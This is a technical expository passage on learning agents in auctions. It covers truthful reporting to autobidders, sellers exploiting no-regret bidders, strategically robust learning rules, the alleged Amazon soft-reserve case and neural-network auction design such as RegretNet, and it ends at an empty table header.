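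These results depend on values staying fixed and agents learning from the start. Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues had earlier found that agents in second-price auctions learn to bid truthfully if values change every round and the agents first bid at random for long enough.

### First-price auctions

Under first-price rules the reverse is true, and bidders should bid less than their value while users should report their true value to their agents. Suppose the agents reach the second-price outcome for whatever values they receive, so that the agent with the higher report wins and pays approximately the lower one. A user's report then determines whether the user wins but not what the user pays. The same is true of a bid in Vickrey's auction, so the user should report truthfully for the same reason.

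Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for two users whose agents are mean-based no-regret learners, up to an error about the size of a bid step. Their proof relies on their convergence theorem, which assumes that the long-run distribution of bids stabilizes. A later theorem by Ahunbay and colleagues does not need this assumption for agents that use gradient ascent with exact gradients, and it implies that a user can gain at most a few bid steps per round by lying. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) extends Kolumbus and Nisan's analysis of first-price outcomes to auctions with reserve prices and to other types of bidder.

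If users can also let their agents pay each other, they have an incentive to do more than report truthfully. In the second-price example, agent 2 loses the auction no matter what it bids, so even a tiny payment would give it a reason to bid zero, and agent 1 would then win for almost nothing. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) proves that users have an incentive to introduce such payments in both first-price and second-price auctions. In second-price auctions with any number of users, an equilibrium between the users can leave the seller with almost no revenue. In first-price auctions with two users, revenue is low but stays above zero.

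### Two advertising slots

The first-price result does not hold in a generalised first-price auction, which sells several slots on a page at once, as search engines often do. The highest bidder gets the top slot, the next bidder gets the one below, and each pays its own bid per click.

Kolumbus and Nisan study two users who both value a click at 1. The top slot brings one click and the bottom slot half a click, so total welfare is 1.5. In the only Nash equilibrium, each bidder bids at most x with probability

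F(x) = x/(1 − x), for x between 0 and 1/2.

A bid of x then earns each bidder (1 − x)(1 + F(x))/2 = 1/2 whatever x is, so the bidders are indifferent between these bids. The seller gets the remaining third of the welfare.

Multiplicative-weights agents instead raise their bids together, as each agent moves to bid just above the other. Once the bids reach 0.5, winning the top slot is worth no more than taking the bottom slot for free, so the bids fall back to zero and start climbing again. Each bid occurs about as often as in the Nash equilibrium, but the two agents' bids are almost equal in every round. Each user earns about 0.52, and the seller's share is 31%.

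False reports reduce the seller's share much further. If one user reports a very high value and the other reports w, the second agent soon bids zero in almost every round and gets the bottom slot for free. The first agent gets the top slot and pays about 0.31w on average. In equilibrium w is about 0.54, so the first user pays 1/6 and earns 5/6, and the second earns 1/2. Together they get 89% of the welfare, and the seller gets 11%.

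Each user would prefer to be the one who reports the high value, but if both do, both lose money. Kolumbus and Nisan calculated these payoffs from a formula for the joint distribution of bids that fits their simulations well. They have not proved that learning produces this distribution.

### Adding randomness to a truthful auction

The problem with second-price auctions extends to other truthful auctions. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) studies all single-item truthful auctions that are deterministic, meaning that the bids alone determine the winner. In its setting, two agents with fixed values learn to bid using multiplicative weights. If the runner-up's learning rate is not much higher than the winner's, and the winner would profit under truthful bidding, then with probability at least 0.99 the runner-up's average bid stays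 below its value, however long the agents play.

The learning rates matter because the runner-up can learn only while the winner is still bidding low. Ignoring constants, a winner with a learning rate of 0.01 stops bidding low after about 1/0.01 = 100 rounds. If the runner-up has the same rate, each of these rounds can multiply the weight of a successful bid by about e^0.01, for a total factor of about e, or 2.7, which is too little to eliminate the other bids. If the runner-up's rate were 0.1 instead, the total factor would be e^10, or about 22,000. In many deterministic auctions, including the second-price auction, the runner-up learns to bid truthfully if the ratio of its rate to the winner's grows without limit as the number of rounds increases.

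A seller cannot count on such a difference in rates. If the agents' rates are fixed before two users draw values from the same distribution, the runner-up's agent has a slower or equal rate at least half the time. Aggarwal and colleagues show that, for uniform values, a second-price auction with a reserve price in this setting earns less than Myerson's optimum by an amount that does not shrink over time.

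Their solution is to make the auction random enough that every bid affects the bidder's expected payoff. In one such auction, the seller picks one of the two bidders by a coin toss and gives it the item with probability equal to its bid. A bid of b therefore wins with probability b/2, and by Myerson's formula the expected payment must be b²/4. A bidder with value v expects

vb/2 − b²/4 = v²/4 − (v − b)²/4.

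Bidding 0.1 away from its true value reduces an agent's payoff by 0.0025 per round, whatever the rival does. An agent that always loses a second-price auction gets no such feedback. Aggarwal and colleagues call an auction strictly incentive compatible if every untruthful bid earns strictly less than the truthful one against any rival bids. They prove that mean-based no-regret agents learn to bid truthfully in all such auctions.

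Mixing a small amount of this auction into a second-price auction makes the mixture strictly incentive compatible. Each agent then learns to bid the value its user reports, regardless of what the other users report. The users are in effect bidding in a truthful auction, so lying to their agents gains them almost nothing in the long run.

The randomness reduces the seller's revenue. With values of 1 and 0.5, the random auction leaves the item unsold a quarter of the time and sells it to the lower bidder another quarter. Expected revenue is 0.3125, compared with 0.5 in a second-price auction with truthful bids. If the seller uses the random auction with probability q in each of T rounds, it loses about qT in total. A smaller q reduces this loss but slows the agents' learning, and the seller also loses revenue while they learn. Learning takes about √T/q rounds for agents with the usual learning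 rate of about 1/√T. The two losses balance when q is about T^(−1/4), for a total of about T^(3/4). No truthful auction that stays the same throughout can do better in general.

A seller that can change the rules once can reduce the loss to about √T by running only the random auction for about √T rounds and then switching permanently to a second-price auction. By then, truthful bids have a lead in the agents' records, which they keep because no other bid does better under second-price rules. For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss falls from the revenue of about 32,000 rounds to that of about 1,000. The seller must set the time of the switch in advance, since otherwise bids could influence it and truthful bidding might stop being optimal.

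These theorems assume that an agent learns what every possible bid would have earned, including its expected payoff from the random auction. An agent that saw only its own wins and payments would have to estimate differences as small as 0.0025 from noisy results, so it would need longer to learn.

### Agents with budgets and targets

Many advertisers give their agent a budget or a target, such as a maximum average cost per sale, instead of a value per click. The agent then tries to win as much value as possible within that limit. Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, ask whether advertisers should report these limits truthfully. In their model, the advertisers also want as much value as possible within their true limits and don't care about unspent money.

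The analysis assumes that after the advertisers report, the agents reach an equilibrium in which none can win more value without breaking its limit. It does not model how the agents learn. An auction is auto-bidding incentive compatible if every equilibrium after a truthful report is at least as good for the advertiser as every equilibrium after a false one.

The second-price auction fails this test. In one example, advertiser 1 has a budget of 20, advertiser 2 has a budget of 49, and four items are sold in separate auctions.

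| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to advertiser 1 | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to advertiser 2 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

Each agent bids by multiplying all its values by a single number, which we can assume is at most 1. If both advertisers report their true budgets, there are two possible outcomes.

| Multipliers of agents 1 and 2 | Items won by advertiser 1 | Value | Payment |
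|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.91 | 1 and 2 | 42.1 | 19.11 |
| 1.00 and 0.217 | 1, 2 and 3 | 72.1 | 10 |

In the better outcome for advertiser 1, its agent bids 30 for item 3. Agent 2 already pays 20 for item 4, so it can't afford item 3 as well. It would win item 4 with any multiplier above 0.2, and its low multiplier makes the other items cheap for agent 1.

If advertiser 1 reports a budget of 10, half its actual budget, only the better outcome remains. To win just items 1 and 2 for at most 10, agent 1 would need agent 2's multiplier to be at most 10/21, or about 0.48. It would also need its own multiplier to be below 0.40, so that it loses item 3. But agent 2 could then buy items 2, 3 and 4 for less than 36, so it would raise its bids.

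Alimohammadi and colleagues show that when agents bid optimally, advertisers can also gain by misreporting their budgets or cost targets in first-price auctions. The same is true of any truthful auction, including randomized ones, that treats bidders symmetrically and whose results do not change when all bids are multiplied by the same number. For two advertisers, they give conditions under which truthful reports are optimal in first- and second-price auctions. Roughly, the two must value the same items highly, so that they compete closely for everything.

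### Comparing like with like

The test is very demanding when there are several equilibria, because it compares the worst result of telling the truth with the best result of lying. A report can fail the test even when compared with itself, because its worst equilibrium can be worse than its best. Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, therefore propose two weaker conditions. One compares the worst equilibrium after each report, as a cautious advertiser would, and the other compares the best, as an optimistic advertiser would.

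They prove that the second-price auction satisfies both conditions for advertisers with cost targets. The theorem applies only to reports below the true target, since a higher report could lead the agent to overspend. It holds for any number of advertisers if agents can choose each bid separately, but for only two if each agent must use a single multiplier.

The result does not extend to budgets. In the example above, the worst outcome for advertiser 1 is worth 42.1 if it tells the truth and 72.1 if it reports 10, so a cautious advertiser would still lie. An optimistic advertiser would have no reason to report 10, because the best outcome is worth 72.1 either way.

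Some of the equilibria in Liaw and Zhu's proof are also unlikely to occur in practice. When bids are unrestricted, Liaw and Zhu construct equilibria in which the winner of each auction bids infinitely high to deter competitors. Learning agents may never reach such bids, in which case the worst and best equilibria are a poor guide to what an advertiser should expect. The agents may not reach an equilibrium either. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) cites work from 2024 showing that bidding dynamics can fail to converge even when an equilibrium exists.

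### One multiplier under first-price rules

The only format that passes the original test in Alimohammadi and colleagues' comparison is a first-price auction in which each agent must use the same multiplier for all its bids. Suppose an advertiser has a return target of 2, meaning it wants at least $2 of value for each dollar spent. Its agent bids half the value of each item and pays its own bid when it wins, so it gets this return. If the advertiser reports a target of 3, the agent bids less and wins fewer items. If it reports 1.5, the agent bids too much and misses the true target. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) concludes that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy here. With budgets, the equilibrium multipliers depend on all the reports, but a higher reported budget never gives an advertiser less value. Under-reporting therefore gains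 nothing, and over-reporting risks spending more than the advertiser has.

However, a single multiplier is not the best way to bid in a first-price auction. Alimohammadi and colleagues point out that an advertiser might get around the restriction to one multiplier by splitting its campaign into several, each with a different limit and its own multiplier.

Liu, Shen and Wang (2026), in *Mechanism Design via Market Clearing-Prices for Value Maximizers*, extend the truthfulness result to advertisers with both a private budget and a private return target. The platform knows the items' values, which it predicts from past data. It finds a multiplier for each advertiser by solving a convex optimisation problem, and the price of each item is the highest resulting bid. The multiplier can't exceed 1 divided by the return target, so with a target of 2 it is at most 1/2. Each advertiser does best to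 report its budget and target truthfully if the others do. The seller earns at least half of the most that any mechanism could collect within the advertisers' limits. The proof assumes that no advertiser could buy everything on its own, and that the platform can divide an item between tied bidders.

Liu and colleagues also give a learning version in which each agent adjusts its multiplier using only its own values and whether it won. Over m auctions, the seller's revenue and each advertiser's value fall short of the equilibrium amounts by a total of order √m, ignoring logarithmic factors. The truthfulness theorem covers only the exact equilibrium. But if the learning agents come equally close to equilibrium after every report, a false report should gain at most an amount per auction that shrinks to zero as m grows. *Auction Design with ROI-Constrained Bidders* (2026) drops the assumption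 of known values and characterises the truthful auctions when both values and return targets are private.

### Advertisers who also care about cost

These truthfulness results no longer hold if advertisers want to keep some of their money. Suppose two advertisers with budgets compete for one type of advertising space under first-price rules. Their agents spend the whole reported budgets and divide the space in proportion to them. If the rival reports 1, an advertiser who values the whole space at 16 and reports B makes a profit of

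16 · B/(B + 1) − B.

The advertiser earns the most by reporting a budget of B = 3, which gets it three quarters of the space and earns it 9. If it actually has 15 to spend and says so, it gets 15/16 of the space and earns nothing. *Pacing Equilibrium in First-Price Auction Markets* (2018) found that incentives to misreport quickly disappear when budgets constrain most bidders, but remain when many bidders have money to spare. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) studies profit-maximising bidders who choose the multiplier themselves, and notes that the resulting strategic game is complicated even without budgets.

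For such advertisers, a truthful budget report is not well defined, because a budget does not fully describe what they want. In *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*, Feng, Lucier and Slivkins (2023) therefore ask how much welfare is lost when everyone chooses limits strategically. They assume the agents reach the first-price equilibrium in which each agent uses one multiplier. If no advertiser can gain by changing its limits, liquid welfare is at least half of the best possible. When advertisers randomise, or do not know each other's preferences, the guarantee falls to a quarter.

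Both guarantees still hold if advertisers can set only a budget. If they can set only a maximum bid, which in this model is equivalent to a return target, the best possible liquid welfare can exceed the equilibrium level by a factor proportional to the number of advertisers. A budget limits an advertiser's total spending even when it does not know how strongly its rivals will compete, while a maximum bid limits only the price of each item.

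## Sellers who exploit a known learning rule

A seller can change the auction rules, unlike users who lie to their agents. A platform may know exactly how its advertisers' agents learn, perhaps because it built them. It can then plan a sequence of rules that earns more than any fixed truthful auction.

When only one company bids on a search term, such as its own name, it only has to meet the seller's reserve price. If the bidder draws a new value each round, the optimal truthful auction is a fixed price r, which earns r times the probability that the value is at least r. The seller can count on this revenue from any no-regret bidder, because such a bidder learns to buy whenever its value exceeds the price. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies how much more a seller could earn by changing the rules over time.

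### Free rounds followed by expensive ones

In one example, the bidder's value is 1/4 in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter. Fixed prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 all earn 1/4 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds. The seller instead lets the bidder choose between two bids. A bid of 0 wins nothing and costs nothing. A bid of 1 always wins, and the bidder pays nothing for it in the first 600 rounds and 1 in each of the last 600.

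Suppose the bidder is mean-based and keeps a separate record for each value, so at each value it makes the bid with the better record. When its value is 1/4, bidding 1 builds up a lead of 150 in the free rounds. After that, bidding 1 loses 3/4 per round, so the lead lasts another 200 rounds.

| Value | Gain per free round | Loss per expensive round | Last round in which it bids 1 | Expected payments |
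|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 800 | 100 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1,200 | 150 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1,200 | 150 |

The seller collects 400, a third more than the best fixed price would earn. The bidder still has no regret. Its total profit is zero at values of 1/4 and 1/2, but no fixed bid would have earned more at either value.

The seller can collect almost all of the bidder's expected value, which is 600 here, by offering more bids and timing the free and expensive periods for each one. Braverman and colleagues prove that one schedule does this for every value distribution and every mean-based algorithm. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several bidders whose values come from the same distribution.

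The bidder doesn't know in round 601 that it should stop overpaying, because it can't see the schedule and so can't tell whether the high price is permanent or a brief exception.

This scheme works only if the bidder bids more than the item is worth to it, which a sensible bidder never does in a first-price auction. The seller can still profit there by lowering the reserve price. Suppose the reserve is 1/2 for 400 rounds and 1/4 for the remaining 800. When the item is worth 1 to the bidder, bidding 1/2 earns 1/2 in every round. Bidding 1/4 earns nothing at first and 3/4 per round later, so its total catches up only in round 1,200, and the bidder pays 1/2 throughout. When the item is worth 1/2, the bidder switches to 1/4 as soon as the reserve falls. A first reserve slightly below 1/2 would give it a reason to buy before then. Total revenue is about 350.

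The bidder wins every round whether its value is 1 or 1/2, but it pays 1/2 on average at value 1 and only 1/3 at value 1/2. This couldn't happen in a truthful auction, because a bidder with value 1 would do better to report 1/2. Low regret allows it because regret compares play only with fixed bids, and the bids made at value 1/2 change over time.

Falling reserve prices are the seller's best strategy against mean-based bidders who never overbid. The gain over a fixed price can be arbitrarily large, but only when values vary enormously. Braverman and colleagues consider a distribution with values up to H, where every fixed price earns about 1. The seller's best revenue then grows like ln ln H, and the expected value like ln H. For H equal to a million, these are about 2.6 and 14, ignoring constants.

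### Robustness and non-manipulability

A learning rule is strategically robust if a seller who knows that all bidders use it earns, on average in the long run, at most Myerson's optimum. Non-manipulability is a stronger property that applies to every game. A learning rule is non-manipulable if no opponent can earn more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. The Stackelberg value is the most an opponent could earn by committing to one strategy, possibly a random one, and letting the learner choose its best reply. Under mild conditions, an opponent can earn this much from any no-regret learner by repeating that strategy. For a seller facing one bidder, the Stackelberg value is Myerson's optimum.

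Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that low swap regret is enough to limit an opponent's average payoff to about the Stackelberg value when the learner's payoffs don't depend on a changing private value. Suppose the learner has no swap regret. Then any action b it used was a best reply to the mixture of actions the opponent used in the same rounds. The opponent could have earned the same amount by committing to that mixture, so its average payoff in those rounds is at most the Stackelberg value. Since this holds for every action the learner used, it also holds for the average over all rounds.

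This protection may take a long time to take effect. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) bounds the opponent's extra payoff by a constant times the learner's average swap regret, but the constant can be huge. If choosing the wrong action lowers the learner's payoff by 0.01 and raises the opponent's by 1, an average swap regret of 0.01 allows an extra payoff of 1.

Low swap regret is also necessary to guarantee protection in every game. For any algorithm that can incur swap regret R, *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) constructs a game in which an opponent earns R/2 more in total than the Stackelberg value allows. The algorithm may still be safe in other games, including auctions.

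When a bidder's values change from round to round, low swap regret at each value separately does not protect it from exploitation. The bidder in the free-rounds example has only two actions, and Deng, Schneider and Sivan prove that low external regret then implies low swap regret. The bidder therefore has low swap regret at each of its values, yet the seller exploits it.

Comparing whole bidding rules reveals the bidder's mistake. In the last 400 rounds, its rule is to bid 1 unless its value is 1/4, and the price is always 1. Replacing this rule with "bid 1 only at a value of 1" would avoid a loss of 1/2 whenever the value is 1/2, for an expected total gain of 50. Mansour and colleagues' polytope swap regret measures the gains from such replacements of whole rules. If the bidder randomises, several mixtures of rules may describe its play, and the definition uses the mixture that gives the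 lowest regret.

Low polytope swap regret makes a learner non-manipulable even with random private values. Rubinstein and Zhao (2024) prove in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* that this condition is also necessary if no value is vanishingly rare. The running time of Mansour and colleagues' algorithm grows with the number of possible rules for choosing a bid based on value, which is ten billion for ten values and ten bids. Zhao notes that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues designed an efficient algorithm for a related kind of swap regret in 2025.

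### A rival bidder can be the manipulator

Rubinstein and Zhao also consider a rival bidder who knows the learner's algorithm. In a first-price auction where the learner's value is fixed, this rival can't earn more than the Stackelberg value against a mean-based no-regret learner.

That can still be a large amount. Suppose both bidders value the item at 1 and the learner wins ties. The rival draws its bid from F(p) = 1/(e(1 − p)), the distribution that gives the worst-case revenue for coarse correlated equilibria. This leaves the learner indifferent between all bids up to 1 − 1/e, and a tiny change to the distribution makes 0 the learner's best bid. Once the learner bids 0, the rival wins whenever it bids more than 0, and earns about 0.37 per round. The seller again receives only 0.26. If both bidders were mean-based learners, competition would have left them almost no profit.

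When the learner's value is random, even the Stackelberg limit no longer caps a rival's earnings. Rubinstein and Zhao construct an auction in which a rival earns much more than this limit against any mean-based learner.

### One bidding rule for all values

Braverman and colleagues proposed a robust algorithm that also compares its play at each value with the bids it would have made at lower values. If a bidder could never have done better by copying the bids it makes at another value, its average wins and payments satisfy the conditions of a truthful auction, so the seller can't earn more than Myerson's optimum. However, the algorithm learns slowly. Kumar, Schneider and Sivan (2024), in *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, put its regret at order T^(7/8). Ignoring constants, that is about 178,000 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for an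 algorithm with regret of order √T.

Kumar and colleagues showed that ordinary gradient ascent is robust in first-price auctions with changing reserves if the learner adjusts its whole bidding rule at once. Suppose values are uniform on [0,1] and the possible bids are 0, 1/4 and 1/2. The bidder bids 0 for values up to 0.3, 1/4 for values from 0.3 to 0.8, and 1/2 above that. The shares of values that lead to each bid, (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), describe this rule completely. This is a quantile representation. (Kumar and colleagues use the equivalent probabilities of bidding at least 1/4 and at least 1/2, which are 0.7 and 0.2.)

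The expected payoff is a concave function of these shares because, as more values lead to a winning bid, the added values are lower and the bidder gains less from winning with them. Gradient ascent therefore has regret of order √T.

Zhao proved in January 2026 that robustness does not require gradient ascent. Any no-regret algorithm becomes robust if it treats the bids as its actions, uses its probabilities as the shares, and receives the gradient of the expected payoff as its rewards.

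Suppose the seller sets a reserve of 1/4 in this round. Imagine a truthful auction in which the bidder reports a value and the auction applies the bidder's current rule to it. This auction awards the item in the same cases, but charges the payment from Myerson's formula. The bidder starts winning at a value of 0.3, so it pays 0.3 whenever it wins. The reward for each bid is this truthful payment minus the actual payment.

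| Bid | Share of values | Truthful payment | Actual payment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |

These rewards are the gradient, apart from a constant that doesn't affect regret. For example, if a tiny share moves from the bid of 0 to the bid of 1/2, the bidder wins at slightly more values just below 0.3 and pays 1/2 slightly more often, so the payoff changes at a rate of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.

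Averaging the last column over the shares gives

average reward = truthful revenue − actual revenue = 0.21 − 0.225 = −0.015.

Always bidding 0 would have given a reward of zero in every round. A no-regret algorithm can't fall behind this alternative by more than its regret, so over T rounds

total actual revenue − total truthful revenue ≤ regret.

The truthful auction may change from round to round, but it never earns more than Myerson's optimum M. With n bidders, we add up their regrets. If they all use multiplicative weights and there are K positive bids, the seller's expected total revenue is at most

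M · T + O(n√(T log K)).

For two bidders with uniform values, 100 positive bids and a million rounds, the second term is about 0.004 per round, ignoring constants, compared with a Myerson optimum of 5/12 (about 0.417).

Sellers can exploit multiplicative weights when it keeps separate records for each value. Suppose one bidder has uniform values, and a bid of 1 wins for free in the first 500,000 rounds and costs 1 in the next 500,000. The seller then collects about 347,000, compared with 250,000 from the best fixed price. At a value of 1/2, the bid of 1 builds up a lead of 250,000 in total payoff during the free rounds, and that lead lasts until the end.

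In the quantile representation, the reward for bidding 1 in a free round is the lowest value at which the bidder currently bids 1, so it approaches zero as the bidder starts bidding 1 at lower values. With a learning rate of 0.001, the lead reaches only about 6,200 and disappears within about 7,200 expensive rounds. The seller collects roughly 12,400 in total.

### What the guarantee requires

The proof uses both of Zhao's conditions on the seller's changing formats. If a higher bid could reduce the chance of winning, the imagined auction would not be truthful. If bidding zero could cost money, always bidding zero would no longer earn a reward of zero, and the seller could charge everyone a fee.

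Each bidder must also know the distribution of its own values to convert shares into value thresholds. After each round, it must be able to work out what it would have won and paid with every possible bid. In a first-price auction, knowing the lowest bid that would have won is enough.

Kumar and colleagues' second algorithm doesn't require the value distribution. It adjusts the thresholds as if values were uniform, and keeps the seller's revenue in first-price auctions within order K√T of Myerson's optimum, provided that the density of values is bounded. It also limits a user's total gain from reporting false values to order K√T. However, this limit assumes that rivals' bids stay the same, so a user might still gain by changing what rival agents learn.

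Kumar and colleagues attribute much of gradient ascent's robustness to correcting its probabilities after every step so that they remain valid. A "lazy" version instead keeps an uncorrected running total, which gives too much weight to old rounds. Zhao's theorem shows that the lazy version is also robust in the quantile representation, so the representation matters more than the correction. Nobody has determined whether gradient ascent with a separate list of bid probabilities for each value is robust in first-price auctions. Even with correction after every step, gradient ascent can have high swap regret and is manipulable in other games.

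### Pricing rules that bidders can't see

A bidder can't calculate the right rewards if the seller conceals the true pricing rule. In August 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission and 22 states sued Amazon over its advertising auctions. They allege that Amazon described these as generalised second-price auctions while applying a "soft reserve", an extra rule that could raise the winner's price up to its own bid. According to the complaint, after this surcharge was increased in 2024, winners of Sponsored Products auctions paid their own bids close to 80% of the time. That figure does not measure how much anyone overpaid. The plaintiffs also allege that Amazon's reports made it hard to compare charges with bids. Amazon disputes that it misled advertisers. It argues that they and their software can adjust bids based on the costs and returns they observe, without knowing the pricing rule.

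Gans (2026), in *Soft Reserves, Learning and Bid Adjustment in Advertising Auctions*, finds that this argument depends on what the platform reports, but doesn't judge whether the allegations are true. If the platform flags each charge that equals the winner's bid, the first flag exposes the soft reserve, because an exact tie with a rival is practically impossible when bids are continuous. If it reports only win rates and average charges, an advertiser that always makes the same bid can't detect the rule.

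For example, suppose the highest rival bid is uniform on [0,1], and the seller charges winners their own bid half of the time and the highest rival bid otherwise. An advertiser that always bids 0.8 wins 80% of auctions and pays an average of 0.6 per win. A genuine second-price auction could produce the same win rate and average price if the highest rival bids in the auctions the advertiser won were spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8.

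An advertiser can detect a soft reserve by changing its bid. If it raises its bid to 0.81, it wins one more auction in every hundred, but its spending per hundred auctions rises by about 1.21. In a second-price auction, the extra win could cost at most 0.81. An advertiser that trusts the second-price description never discovers the soft reserve, because bidding its value should already be optimal and it has no reason to try another bid. One with slight doubts lowers its bid only slightly, which produces little evidence. The number of auctions it needs before it considers a soft reserve more likely than not is at least inversely proportional to its initial doubt.

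Amazon's argument is stronger for software that tries many bids and learns from actual charges, since those charges are enough for it to learn that lower bids earn more. But if the software calculates its payoffs from the published second-price rule, its rewards leave out the surcharges. Its regret guarantee, and any revenue limit that follows from it, then applies to prices under the published rule instead of the prices actually charged.

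Gans also shows that if all advertisers are alike and know about the soft reserve, they lower their bids until the seller earns no more than in a second-price auction. Any extra revenue therefore comes from advertisers that have not adjusted. Until all have adjusted, an advertiser that still bids its full value can win a placement that is worth more to a better-informed rival.

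## Auction rules learned by neural networks

In the earlier sections, bidders learned to bid under rules the seller chose. A neural network can also learn the rules themselves, which determine who wins and what they pay. The designer wants rules that give bidders no incentive to misreport their values and that earn as much revenue as possible.

### Why several items are hard to sell

Myerson's lemma characterizes which single-item auctions are incentive compatible, and it relies on each bidder having only one value to misreport. When an auction sells several items, a bidder reports a list of values and can misreport any combination of them.

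Finding the auction that earns the most is difficult even with one bidder and two items. Suppose the bidder's values are independent and uniform on [0,1]. Selling each item separately at its best price, 1/2, earns 0.5 on average. Selling the items only as a pair, for about 0.82, earns 0.544. Manelli and Vincent proved in 2006 that the best truthful auction lets the bidder buy either item alone for 2/3 or both for about 0.86. It earns 0.549.

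No general method produces such menus. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) states that truthfulness with several items requires the allocation to be cyclically monotone. This means that if each value list in any loop of possible lists is given the items meant for the next, the total value must not rise. The condition is exact, but it rarely leads to a formula for the best auction, which may need a long menu or lotteries over items. For several bidders, Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026), in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, know of only one exact solution with dominant-strategy truthfulness, and it covers two items with only two possible values each.

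Designers can instead restrict values to a grid and solve a linear program, but the program quickly becomes very large. In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017) tried this for two bidders and three items, with five levels per value. The program had about 100,000 variables and four million constraints, and took 69 hours to solve. The grid was so coarse that bidders could still gain 0.019 on average by lying about their values.

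### How RegretNet works

Dütting and colleagues' alternative, RegretNet, consists of two neural networks that both take every bidder's reported value for every item as input.

The allocation network computes a score for each bidder and item, plus a score for leaving each item unsold. A softmax function turns the scores for each item into probabilities that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2 for bidder 1, 1 for bidder 2 and 0 for no sale become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

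The payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder. The bidder pays that fraction of its expected value, which is calculated from the values it reports. A truthful bidder therefore never pays more than its expected value. For example, if a bidder reports 0.8 for an item that it gets with probability 0.67, the expected value is 0.54, and a fraction of 0.6 makes the payment 0.32.

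Nothing in this architecture makes the auction truthful, so training has to do it. Write uᵢ(vᵢ; v′, v₋ᵢ) for the payoff of a bidder with true values vᵢ that reports v′ while the others report v₋ᵢ. Bidder i's incentive violation is

rᵢ = E[ max over v′ of uᵢ(vᵢ; v′, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ; vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) ],

where the average is over all bidders' values. The literature calls this quantity regret, which explains the network's name. It is zero for every bidder exactly when the auction is dominant-strategy incentive compatible, apart from value profiles that occur with probability zero. (A value profile lists every bidder's values.)

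Training minimises the augmented Lagrangian

−(average revenue) + Σ λᵢrᵢ + (ρ/2)(Σ rᵢ)²,

in which the multipliers λᵢ and the constant ρ set the cost of a violation. It repeats these steps:

1. Draw 128 value profiles from the known distribution.
2. For each bidder and profile, take a trial misreport and move it 25 steps in the direction that raises the bidder's payoff. The gain over truthful reporting is the estimated violation.
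3. Adjust the weights of both networks slightly to reduce the loss, using the misreports from step 2.
4. After every 100 batches, increase each λᵢ by ρrᵢ.

The last step keeps raising the penalty on violations that persist. Suppose a change to the rule would add 0.02 to revenue and 0.01 to one bidder's violation. If we ignore the quadratic term, the change improves the training objective while λ is below 2 and worsens it once λ is above 2. Training therefore mostly raises revenue at first and mostly removes violations later.

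For one bidder and two items with uniformly distributed values, RegretNet earned 0.554, compared with the optimum of 0.550 given in the paper, and its average violation of incentive compatibility was below 0.001. No truthful auction can beat the optimum, so the extra revenue comes from this violation. A plot of the learned rule closely matches the optimal menu. For two bidders and two items, where the optimum is unknown, RegretNet earned 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best auction from an earlier search over a restricted class of truthful rules. Dütting and colleagues also trained auctions for five bidders and ten items, each in under 13 hours.

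### What an average violation can hide

Suppose a rule lets a bidder gain 0.1 by lying on 1% of value profiles and nothing on the rest. Its average violation is 0.001, the same as for a rule where lying always gains 0.001. The difference matters to a bidder whose values stay fixed from round to round, because it could be in the 1% every time. A test on 10,000 profiles would include about 100 where lying gains 0.1, so reporting the largest violation along with the average would reveal the problem. But if lying helped on only 0.001% of profiles, the test would probably miss them.

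The measure overstates the danger of misreporting in one respect, because it takes the maximum before averaging. The best misreport may therefore depend on the other bidders' reports, which a real bidder usually can't see.

A more serious problem is that the search may miss the best deviation, as with the utility loss of trained bidders. Consider a rule that sells one item for 0.5, except that anyone who reports a value between 0.730 and 0.731 pays only 0.4. Every bidder with a value above 0.5 could save 0.1 by reporting 0.7305. If values are uniform, the true average violation is about 0.055. But the payoff is flat on either side of the narrow band, so a gradient search finds the band only if it starts inside it. With one random start per profile, the search would estimate a violation of about 0.00005, a thousand times too low. A neural network's output changes less abruptly, but it can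 also have narrow peaks.

*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that regret had been underestimated in published auction networks. Its method first changes a bidder's report for one item at a time, trying 1,000 values for each. With ten items, this takes 10,000 trials per bidder and profile, whereas trying every combination would take 10³⁰. The best of these single-item lies gives a lower bound on regret. The method then uses the lies, separately and combined, as starting points for a gradient search.

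The method was applied to RegretNet and two of its successors, ALGnet and RegretFormer. ALGnet treats training as a game between the auctioneer and a player that looks for misreports. RegretFormer, from *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022), uses the kind of attention layers used in language models.

| Network | Bidders × items | Violation by its original search | Violation by the new search |
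|---|---|---|---|
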